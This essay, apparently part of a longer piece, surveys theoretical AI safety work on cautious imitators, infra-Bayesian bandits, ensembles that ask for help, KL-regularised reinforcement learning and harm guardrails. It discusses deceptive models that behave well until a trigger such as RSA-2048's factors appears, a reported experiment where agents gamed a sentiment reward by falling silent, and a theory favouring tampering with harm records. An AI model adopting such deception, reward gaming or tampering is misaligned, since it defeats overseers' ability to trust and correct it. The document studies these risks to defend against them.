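Kosoy's alternative is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel. In it, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave some behavior unspecified. For example, a hypothesis might be that the clerk accepts everything less than 30 days old and refuses everything more than 90 days old, with no restriction in between. This is true of a clerk with a 65-day limit, and also of one who decides about 50-day-old items according to the weather. The learner judges an action by its worst expected result over the set.

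*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference with a bet. Omega, an extremely good predictor, will ask Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". Bob can decline to bet, or he can answer and win $1.10 if he is right and lose $1 if he is wrong. Bob is an ordinary Bayesian and assumes that his answers have no influence on the truth, so the bet looks worth 5 cents to him. But his intended answers to both questions are correct only a quarter of the time. In every other case, Omega can ask a question that he will get wrong. His average result is

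1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet has a negative expected value under at least one of them, so she declines to bet and loses nothing.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turned this idea into a learning problem, which later papers call robust bandits. The learner picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Let V* be the highest average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee. The learner's regret after T rounds is

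T × V* − the expected total reward.

At least one hypothesis on the list must still be true, but it can be incomplete. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call this assumption "much weaker and more realistic". In one of their examples, a self-driving car can partly predict what other cars will do from physics and common driving habits, but the quirks of individual drivers have no known probabilities, and a hypothesis can leave them unspecified.

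Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for a wide range of such problems. For robust linear bandits, their regret bound grows with √T and in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class, while the earlier bound grew with the square of the dimension. They don't address how much computation their method needs.

Kosoy and Pathak do so in October 2026 for a special case. The actions and outcomes are points inside balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome has to satisfy. Their simplest algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the combinations of action and average outcome it currently treats as possible. It first tries any action for which the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome. After that, each time it chooses, it picks the action with the best worst case within the ellipsoid, repeats that action for n rounds,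 and averages the outcomes to reduce the noise. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid.

This algorithm's regret grows roughly as

n + T/√n,

which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds call for blocks of 10,000 rounds and give a regret on the order of 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak's main algorithm brings this down to √T, or about 1,000, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But several small generalisations of the special case are NP-hard, which means that no algorithm is expected to solve them all quickly. Kosoy and Pathak call their work a small step, and a person's behaviour is very far from a set of linear equations.

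Even a fast algorithm for the general problem would not rule out catastrophes. If the worst possible loss in a round is 1, a regret of 1,000 leaves room for a thousand such rounds. The guarantee is also only as good as V*. If the true hypothesis allows the shop to be ruined whatever the program does, V* already accounts for that possibility, and the shop may be ruined even if the program has no regret. The hypotheses must therefore be detailed enough to rule out disasters, and it isn't clear how much easier this is than describing the demonstrator completely.

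Christiano expected that a useful theorem about imitators could not assume realizability, but he was fairly uncertain whether infra-Bayesianism would make such a theorem possible. Kosoy said in the same thread that she had some idea of how it would work. The papers since then bound how much reward an agent loses, which is a different problem from limiting an imitator's queries when some hypotheses are malign.

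### Gradient descent keeps one model

A learner can lose the correct model's protection even when that model is on the list. Gradient descent starts a neural network with random parameters and changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the network's errors on the training data. At the end, the designers have one network rather than a list of alternatives ranked by weight.

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger compared neural network training to MAP prediction, which uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight and has an error bound proportional to 1/w, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. In this comparison, a network's "prior weight" is roughly how easily training can find it. Suppose a deceptive model has a weight of 0.51 and the correct one has 0.49. A cautious imitator with a small α would consult both and ask the demonstrator when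 they disagree. A MAP learner would keep only the deceptive model, so the correct one would never affect a decision. Hubinger therefore found little reassurance in the space containing a correct model if the search doesn't find it.

He expected developers to keep using local search, which moves from each candidate model to a nearby one, because at any level of computing power it finds a good model more efficiently than tracking every candidate does. He thought even unlimited computing power wouldn't change this, because there would always be a better use for the extra computation than imitating a perfect Bayesian.

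Cohen found it hard to imagine an agent doing human-level science if it settled for the easiest model to find. People generate many explanations and design experiments to choose between them, and even understanding an ambiguous remark takes at least two guesses at its meaning and a clarifying question. He thought local search was a less efficient path to human-level intelligence, but he didn't rule it out. He expected a capable system to consider any model a human could think of.

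Hubinger answered that gradient descent doesn't have to do science itself, because it only has to find a network that does. Evolution can't do science either, but it produced people who can. Cohen then suggested that the trained network might compare many models of the world during a single prediction. That may well be true, but it wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the comparison would take place inside the network, and a deceptive network could consider the correct answer and still give another.

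Kosoy didn't accept a sharp division between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate a Bayesian one, in the sense that it needs only limited data to learn whatever has reasonable weight under some rich prior. Researchers would still have to prove such a bound for a particular algorithm and then modify the algorithm to ask when unsure. She considered the lack of a good mathematical theory of neural networks a separate and broader problem. Hubinger thought most of the danger came from that broader problem. He agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but not that the error bounds would therefore apply to it.

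The disagreement matters because the approximation can be good on average and still lack a useful bound. In Li and Teng's result, for example, a tiny total error under the mixture becomes η/w in one environment.

### Training a predictor to admit doubt

Kosoy proposed teaching a network to behave like a cautious learner by training it on a huge variety of synthetic worlds. In each world, the network can predict what will happen or decline and ask. A declined prediction earns 0. Otherwise the reward is

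1 − (1 − b) × the largest value of (p + c)/(q + c),

where p is the probability that the network gives to an outcome, q is the true probability, and b and c are small constants. The largest value is taken over all outcomes, so a single badly overestimated probability determines the reward.

With b = 0.1 and c = 0.001, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. If the network assigns probability 1 to something that can't happen, it loses about 900, so it should answer only when the chance of such an error is below about one in 9,000. Kosoy said this exact formula was probably not quite right.

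She argued for the plan on the grounds that a malign system, one that misleads people on purpose, must contain the information that its prediction is false and must have recognised that other explanations fit the data. Another system of similar ability could use the same information to decline to predict. Since this skill doesn't depend on the details of our world, a learning algorithm strong enough to produce the malign system should be able to produce the cautious one from synthetic data.

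Hubinger objected that the parameters of a deceptive network may contain only a simple goal and a general ability to plan, which together produce the deception when the network runs. Designers may therefore have no separate component for recognising the false prediction that they could reuse. He also expected a network that pursues Kosoy's reward to be harder to find than one that pursues some arbitrary simple goal. Kosoy replied that her reward wasn't complicated, and that the same ability to plan could serve it. She seems right that the formula for the reward is short, but that doesn't guarantee that training produces a network that pursues the reward, which was Hubinger's main concern.

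He also thought that no useful system could learn only from synthetic worlds. Successful networks have designs that suit the kinds of data people actually have, and he expected later training on real data to override whatever the network had learned before. His earlier objection that a capable model could tell whether it was being trained or used would also apply again if the network trained on real text.

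Kosoy answered that this would be possible only if the realizability assumption were false, and that the problem would then be the assumption rather than the difference between neural networks and Bayesian learners. Hubinger agreed that this was the problem under Kosoy's definition of realizability, and he seriously questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice.

### Asking when separately trained models disagree

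A simpler way to recover several hypotheses is to train several networks. Kosoy suggested starting gradient descent from different random parameters, or adding noise to it, and treating the results as the top few models. The system would act when the models agree and ask a human when they don't.

Christiano's first concern was the extra computation. An efficient algorithm probably runs one hypothesis most of the time, and he estimated that running enough of them to expect a correct one would multiply the computation for each prediction by about ε/δ, the ratio of malign to correct weight. If malign models are a thousand times as easy to find as correct ones, the designers need on the order of a thousand networks. If the ratio is 2^100, they need about 10^30.

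Kosoy hoped that a good algorithm could do better, because a malign hypothesis is an efficient program that considers both its own world and the one it is attacking. Christiano replied that the malign hypothesis only has to consider a short list, whereas the learner needs a list broad enough to include the truth. Kosoy thought it might be enough for the learner to find the true hypothesis whenever it finds another hypothesis that has done so, but she didn't know how to prove this.

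*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives a similar estimate in terms of training runs. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of producing a safe model, about ten runs should give a good chance of producing at least one. If the runs are independent, ten give a 65 per cent chance, and reaching 99 per cent takes 44. If the chance per run is 0.01 per cent, reaching 99 per cent takes about 46,000 runs.

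But the runs may not be independent. The 10 per cent may reflect doubt about whether the training method works at all. In that case, either all 44 models are safe or none is, and the chance of having a safe one is still 10 per cent. The prospectus says this is close to the truth, because most of the uncertainty is about the method.

Hubinger also said there was strong evidence that models from the same basic training process behave very similarly. Large networks tend to vary little between runs, and he expected them to vary even less as they grow. A commenter suggested that this happens because the networks share the same built-in biases toward some explanations over others and learn from the same data, which may contain patterns that predict well in training but that a person would never rely on.

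The table shows how shared errors affect a rule that acts when the models agree. Each model is wrong on 10 per cent of dangerous decisions, and the models that are wrong all give the same answer. In the last column, a common flaw makes every model wrong on the same 5 per cent of these decisions, and their other errors are independent.

| Number of models | All wrong, with independent errors | All wrong, with a common flaw |
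|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 5% |

Adding more models can't reduce the figures in the last column below 5 per cent. Shared errors also make models disagree less often. Two models with independent errors disagree on 18 per cent of these decisions, but two with the common flaw disagree on only 9.5 per cent. Because the second pair makes fewer queries, it appears to have learned its task better, even though it is more dangerous.

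Researchers can look for shared errors by giving models the same test questions. If two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 per cent, so a much higher rate means that their errors have a common cause. But a low rate would give little assurance about malign models, which make no deliberate errors on ordinary questions. Two such models could make unrelated arithmetic mistakes and still betray at the same moment.

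The commenter who worried about shared errors still felt safer with several networks than with one, and thought the method would reduce the problem but not solve it. Cohen agreed that networks trained this way may make correlated errors. He claimed a solution only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

Kosoy also suggested a method that doesn't rely on chance to produce disagreement. For each prediction, the designers could train a second network to fit the same data but predict the opposite, and compare how long the two take to train or how large their parameters become. If the second is nearly as easy to find, the data don't settle the case and the system should ask. This could expose a malign prediction even if every ordinary training run would have made it. But it would require a new training run for every prediction, and to decide how much extra difficulty is acceptable, the designers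 would have to guess how much harder the correct model is to find than a malign one.

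## Later guarantees that try to avoid the dependence on prior weight

Most of the guarantees discussed so far either limit the number of errors but not the harm each one does, or prevent errors by having the learner ask more questions as the correct hypothesis's prior weight w shrinks. The learner in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) needs no prior over hypotheses. Unlike a KWIK learner, it may sometimes be wrong about what its mentor (the human it can ask) would do, as long as those mistakes do little harm.

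On each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all T steps unharmed. A learner that takes a 0.1 per cent risk on each of a thousand steps has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Ordinary regret bounds allow total regret to grow as long as the average per step falls, whereas Plaut and colleagues want the total to approach zero as T grows.

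The learner never observes the risks, because people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It has to learn from the mentor's answers and apply them to similar situations. This relies on an assumption called local generalization, under which copying what the mentor did in another situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. Suppose the distance between two returns is the difference in price, and L is 0.0001 per dollar. Treating a $50 item like a $40 one then adds a risk of at most 0.1 per cent. The $50,000 necklace is so far from both that the assumption gives no useful limit on the risk, so the learner should ask the mentor.

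### Why a few questions are not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner whose questions become a vanishing share of its steps, there is a case where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is split into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises towards the middle as steeply as local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the right action in one section doesn't help predict the right action in the next.

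With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong choice carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, and about 900,000 of its steps fall in them. If half its guesses there are wrong, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. The learner could ask once in every section, but over a longer run the adversary can use more sections, keeping their number far above the number of questions and far below the number of steps.

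The learner in this example fails because the mentor could have any combination of habits across the sections. It fails even though no single decision is very dangerous and no hypothesis is designed to err at a critical moment. A guarantee therefore has to restrict which mentors are possible.

### The complexity of a class in place of a prior weight

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, d, the number of errors an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that sees the correct answer after every step. For N policies, d is at most log2(N), because the halving algorithm never makes more errors than that. But d can be much smaller, and it is 1 for the 2^20 gift-card codes.

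The dimension plays the role that log2(1/w) played in the mistake bound, but it describes the whole class rather than one hypothesis. The designers therefore don't have to guess how much weight the correct policy deserves, but they do have to know a class that contains it.

Some very simple classes have an infinite Littlestone dimension. If the clerk's time limit can be any number of days, including fractions, an adversary can force errors forever by always presenting an item whose age falls in the range still in doubt. For these classes, Plaut and colleagues use the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of yes-or-no decisions. For time limits it is 1, because no limit refuses the newer of two items and accepts the older. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary can only choose a distribution from which situations are drawn, and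 no group of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely under that distribution as under a uniform one.

The algorithm keeps weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the class. On each step it draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights. On some steps, chosen at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree. It also checks whether the mentor has ever taken the proposed action in a similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how bad each one can be.

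The table shows what the paper's lemmas imply when one number describes each situation and both d and L are 1. It leaves out the questions that the similarity check adds.

| Steps | Questions asked at random | Limit on expected mistakes | Most risk added per mistake | Limit on total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 100,000 | about 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| A billion | 32 million | about 43,000 | 1 in a million | 4% |

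The learner may make more mistakes in a longer run, but each one does much less harm because the standard of similarity is stricter. The limit on mistakes is proportional to the logarithm of the number of policies in the finite set, and that number is at most (eT/d)^d. A uniform prior over the set would give each policy a weight of one divided by that number, so the limit still depends on the logarithm of a prior weight. This dependence is tolerable because the logarithm multiplies a small harm.

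When n numbers describe each situation, the bound on total regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Both bounds also grow in proportion to d.

A malign policy gains little here from a long record of correct predictions. Even when the learner follows it, the learner takes the proposed action only if the mentor has done the same thing in a similar situation. This protection depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose a malign policy proposes accepting a necklace returned with a forged receipt dated yesterday. If the program compares returns only by age, this one resembles hundreds that the clerk accepted, so the program accepts it without querying the clerk. Local generalization doesn't hold when returns are described only by age, so the theorem no longer applies.

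Plaut and colleagues point out that the learner doesn't need to know L or have a full description of each situation. It only has to measure the distance to the nearest relevant question it has already asked. That is still a lot to require. Hubinger's malign model, which waits for the factors of RSA-2048 to appear in the news, would have to register an article containing them as unfamiliar, although it reads like any other news story.

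### When a mistake changes everything afterwards

Their 2024 paper ends with an open problem about agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe in a world that never restarts. The follow-up by Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, solves a version of this problem. Its equivalent of Kosoy's trap is a choice between two unlabelled actions, one leading permanently to Heaven and the other to Hell.

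The new definition of regret compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1. The definition avoids the problem of the bankrupt shop, in which a program ruined its owner and then kept a good score by correctly doing nothing.

The proof starts with an ordinary learner that receives the correct answer on every step. If it receives only a random k of the T answers, its expected number of mistakes grows by a factor of at most about T/k. Adding the check for similarity turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe. The proof then shows that such a learner also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. One mistake can put the agent in a worse state for the rest of the run, so each unit of catastrophe risk may reduce total reward by up to about T. The total risk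 therefore has to approach zero, and a falling average risk per step isn't enough.

The regret and the number of questions both grow roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring the constants, the share of steps with a question falls to 1 per cent after 10^8 steps if n is 1, after 10^12 if n is 2, and after 10^44 if n is 10. At one decision a second, those steps would take about three years, 32,000 years and 3 × 10^36 years. The formula contains no prior weight, but describing a person's situation surely takes more than ten numbers, so the guarantee would still take far too long to become useful.

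Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is barely slower than T when n is large. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples at the start so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space. They also compare the agent's need for exact distances to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

Kosoy's delegative agent can eventually do better than its adviser, but her theorem assumes a finite number of states, and its bound on regret grows in proportion to that number. The new theorem allows infinitely many states but guarantees only that its agent will approach the mentor's performance.

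### Staying close to an imitator

Another approach lets an AI system pursue rewards but penalises its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model of a trusted person. When developers fine-tune language models this way, they penalise divergence from a base model trained only to predict text.

Cohen and colleagues explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this gives little assurance. Suppose the clerk would never accept the year-old necklace, but a well-trained imitator gives a 1 per cent chance that he would. The clerk's divergence from the imitator on this decision is only 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and training can do little more than keep this figure small. An agent that always accepts the necklace diverges from the imitator by 4.6 nats, which a large reward may outweigh, but its divergence from the clerk is infinite.

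Every model of the trusted person has a malign twin that copies it until some unprecedented event, and the penalty for adopting the twin's plan is roughly the number of bits that the twin adds. The theorem shows that the twin adds at most the bits needed to describe the reward, the event, a number used in the search for a good enough plan, and the code for that search. This limit doesn't depend on how long the agent will act or on the prior weight of the correct model.

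A malign hypothesis can therefore do harm with much less weight than it needs in other settings. A twin with a millionth of the original's weight would lose any majority vote, and an imitator that samples from the mixture would rarely follow it. But an agent that searches for reward can find the twin's plan and carry it out every time, with a KL divergence from the mixture of about 14 nats.

More training data hardly helps, because it makes the twin harder to describe only by using up simple events that could have triggered it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite very large datasets.

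Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes, is a worse measure of closeness. Even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely.

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation. An open language model, Mixtral, played the student and also served as the base model. The agent earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats.

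The agents learned to say nothing. Silence from the teacher usually led to silence from the student, which the program scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few silent turns. After that, the base model gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

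A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has written "I didn't want to bother you." They then had another language model, GPT-3.5, compare the teachers in pairs.

| Comparison | Preferred as the better teacher | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
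|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agents | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agents | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

When the conversation was longer but the budget stayed the same, the share of silent turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Developers who set a penalty per token could therefore miss how much a small total divergence allows.

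This is good evidence that a small budget can produce a lasting change in behaviour. The evidence about malign plans is weaker, because nothing in the experiment waits for an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues also note that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that plans with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use the cautious imitator as the base, which does connect the agent to the trusted person. As long as the correct model is in the top set, any policy within b nats of the cautious imitator is also within b nats of the person, for every b. But the designers must again estimate w to set the threshold α low enough. There may also be no policy close enough to the cautious imitator, so the agent must be free to stop and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues think a group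 of separately trained models might approximate the top set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis.

### Blocking actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

A learner could also use its hypotheses to estimate harm directly. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study guardrails, which block an agent's action if it looks too dangerous. They imagine a committee of wise people who each have a theory that fits the evidence, and one of them is right. A majority vote may ignore that member, but if the committee acts on the highest of its members' estimates of harm, it can't underestimate the true risk.

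Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues take posterior weights into account. Their simplest result assumes that the data are independent draws from an unchanging source. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. The true theory needs only a prior weight above zero, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough. If a malign theory differs from the true one only on a kind of request that makes up one in a million observations, exposing it will typically take about a million observations. If the world changes after the data end, the assumption of an unchanging source fails.

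They prove two results for data that can change in any way. In both, δ stands for an allowed probability of failure and not for a limit on prior weight. In the weaker one, the true probability of harm is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

the largest value of (posterior weight × predicted harm) / (δ × w).

For w = 10^(−6) and δ = 0.01, the bound divides by wδ = 10^(−8). Showing that an action's risk is below 1 per cent therefore requires every theory's posterior weight times its predicted harm to be below 10^(−10). The bound is useless if even one theory with a posterior weight of 10^(−8) or more predicts harm with certainty.

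The stronger result uses the cautious imitator's top set. If α is below δ × w, the highest estimate of harm in the top set is never below the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the program in the shop is considering a refund, α is 0.01, and four theories disagree about the risk.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted risk of harm | In the top set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.1% | yes |
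| B | 0.300 | 0.2% | yes |
| C | 0.099 | 30% | yes |
| D | 0.001 | 90% | no |

The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is about 3.2 per cent, so a guardrail that allows risks of up to 5 per cent would approve the refund. The cautious guardrail uses C's figure of 30 per cent and blocks the refund.

A smaller w forces the designers to lower α, though it doesn't loosen this bound directly. Lowering α lets more theories into the top set, which makes it more likely that one of them classifies a harmless action as dangerous. If w is 2^(−10^14), Christiano's figure for a person, almost any action would probably be dangerous according to some theory in the set, so the prior weight would limit how useful the agent can be.

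The paper's experiment shows this trade-off. An agent chooses among ten slot machines, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A machine's average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The 1,024 possible lists have equal prior weight. An unusually high payout triggers an explosion that ends the game, so pursuing reward leads the agent towards danger. Otherwise the game lasts up to 25 turns.

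Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. With α close to 1, the cautious guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but also earned little reward. At values in between, the cautious guardrail did about as well as one based on the average risk.

With w = 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and guaranteeing 99 per cent reliability requires an α of about 0.00001. At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for safer actions. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

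Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many deaths when it accepted a 10 per cent risk per turn. Taking that risk on all 25 turns gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't limit the total risk, which is what Plaut and colleagues wanted to control.

As long as the true theory is in the top set, a malign theory can't get a dangerous action approved by rating it safe. It can still get safe actions blocked by rating them harmful. In the extreme, it could rule out every action except the one it favours, though that action would be approved only if the true theory also rates it safe enough. The cautious imitator would refute such a theory by asking a question. A guardrail that only blocks an action never observes the result, so the theory may survive indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and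 suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

They also consider a rival theory that predicts when people will record harm, rather than when harm occurs. Accurate data can't separate the two theories, because they agree as long as the records are accurate. If someone tampers with the records, the rival predicts the false entries better and gains weight. But with a small enough α, both theories are in the top set before the first tampering, so the guardrail can block the tampering if the true theory counts it as harm.

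### Counting dangerous predictors instead of hypotheses

LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Bengio founded, has since worked on a guarantee about the training process itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data keep claims separate from facts. If a customer writes that a necklace was bought yesterday, the data include the fact that the customer wrote this, and the network separately estimates whether it is true. The network should therefore learn to explain people's goals and deceptions without adopting them.

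Training never rewards the network for what its predictions bring about. In use, a guardrail asks the network how much harm an answer would cause and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, it raises the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that

the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R.

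Suppose the predictors that random initialisation could produce are grouped by their distance from the exact Bayesian posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were 10^(−12) and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

These two numbers replace w, but the theorem doesn't supply their values. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates of risk, or very large ones. For example, if a plan works only when 100 safety checks all fail, and each check fails independently with probability 1/2 for a random predictor, only one predictor in 2^100 would allow the plan. They argue that C is modest because training contains no signal that favours harmful outcomes.

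The weak point is the independence of the checks, because a network that plans towards a hidden goal could fail all 100 for the same reason, just as a malign hypothesis needs only one rule to produce many false predictions. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a planner would have to show up in the network's written explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare among equally accurate predictors. They admit that a network may encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

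The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks isn't very reassuring by itself, because accurate, harmless predictors are also extremely rare there, and training finds them. The risk depends on the proportion of dangerous predictors among those that come equally close to the posterior. This proportion closely resembles the ratio of malign to correct weight, and the argument that it is small relies on the same kind of guess about whether dangerous or harmless predictors are easier to find.

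The guarantee also does not cover harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause. It covers an error like M's over the necklace only if making that error would require the network's estimate of the harm to be very far from the posterior.

More computing power brings the network closer to the posterior, but it doesn't correct the posterior, which may itself be wrong. A perfectly trained network would reproduce the posterior, including the predictions of the malign hypotheses in it. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, and they don't settle whether the data contain enough information to make it safe.
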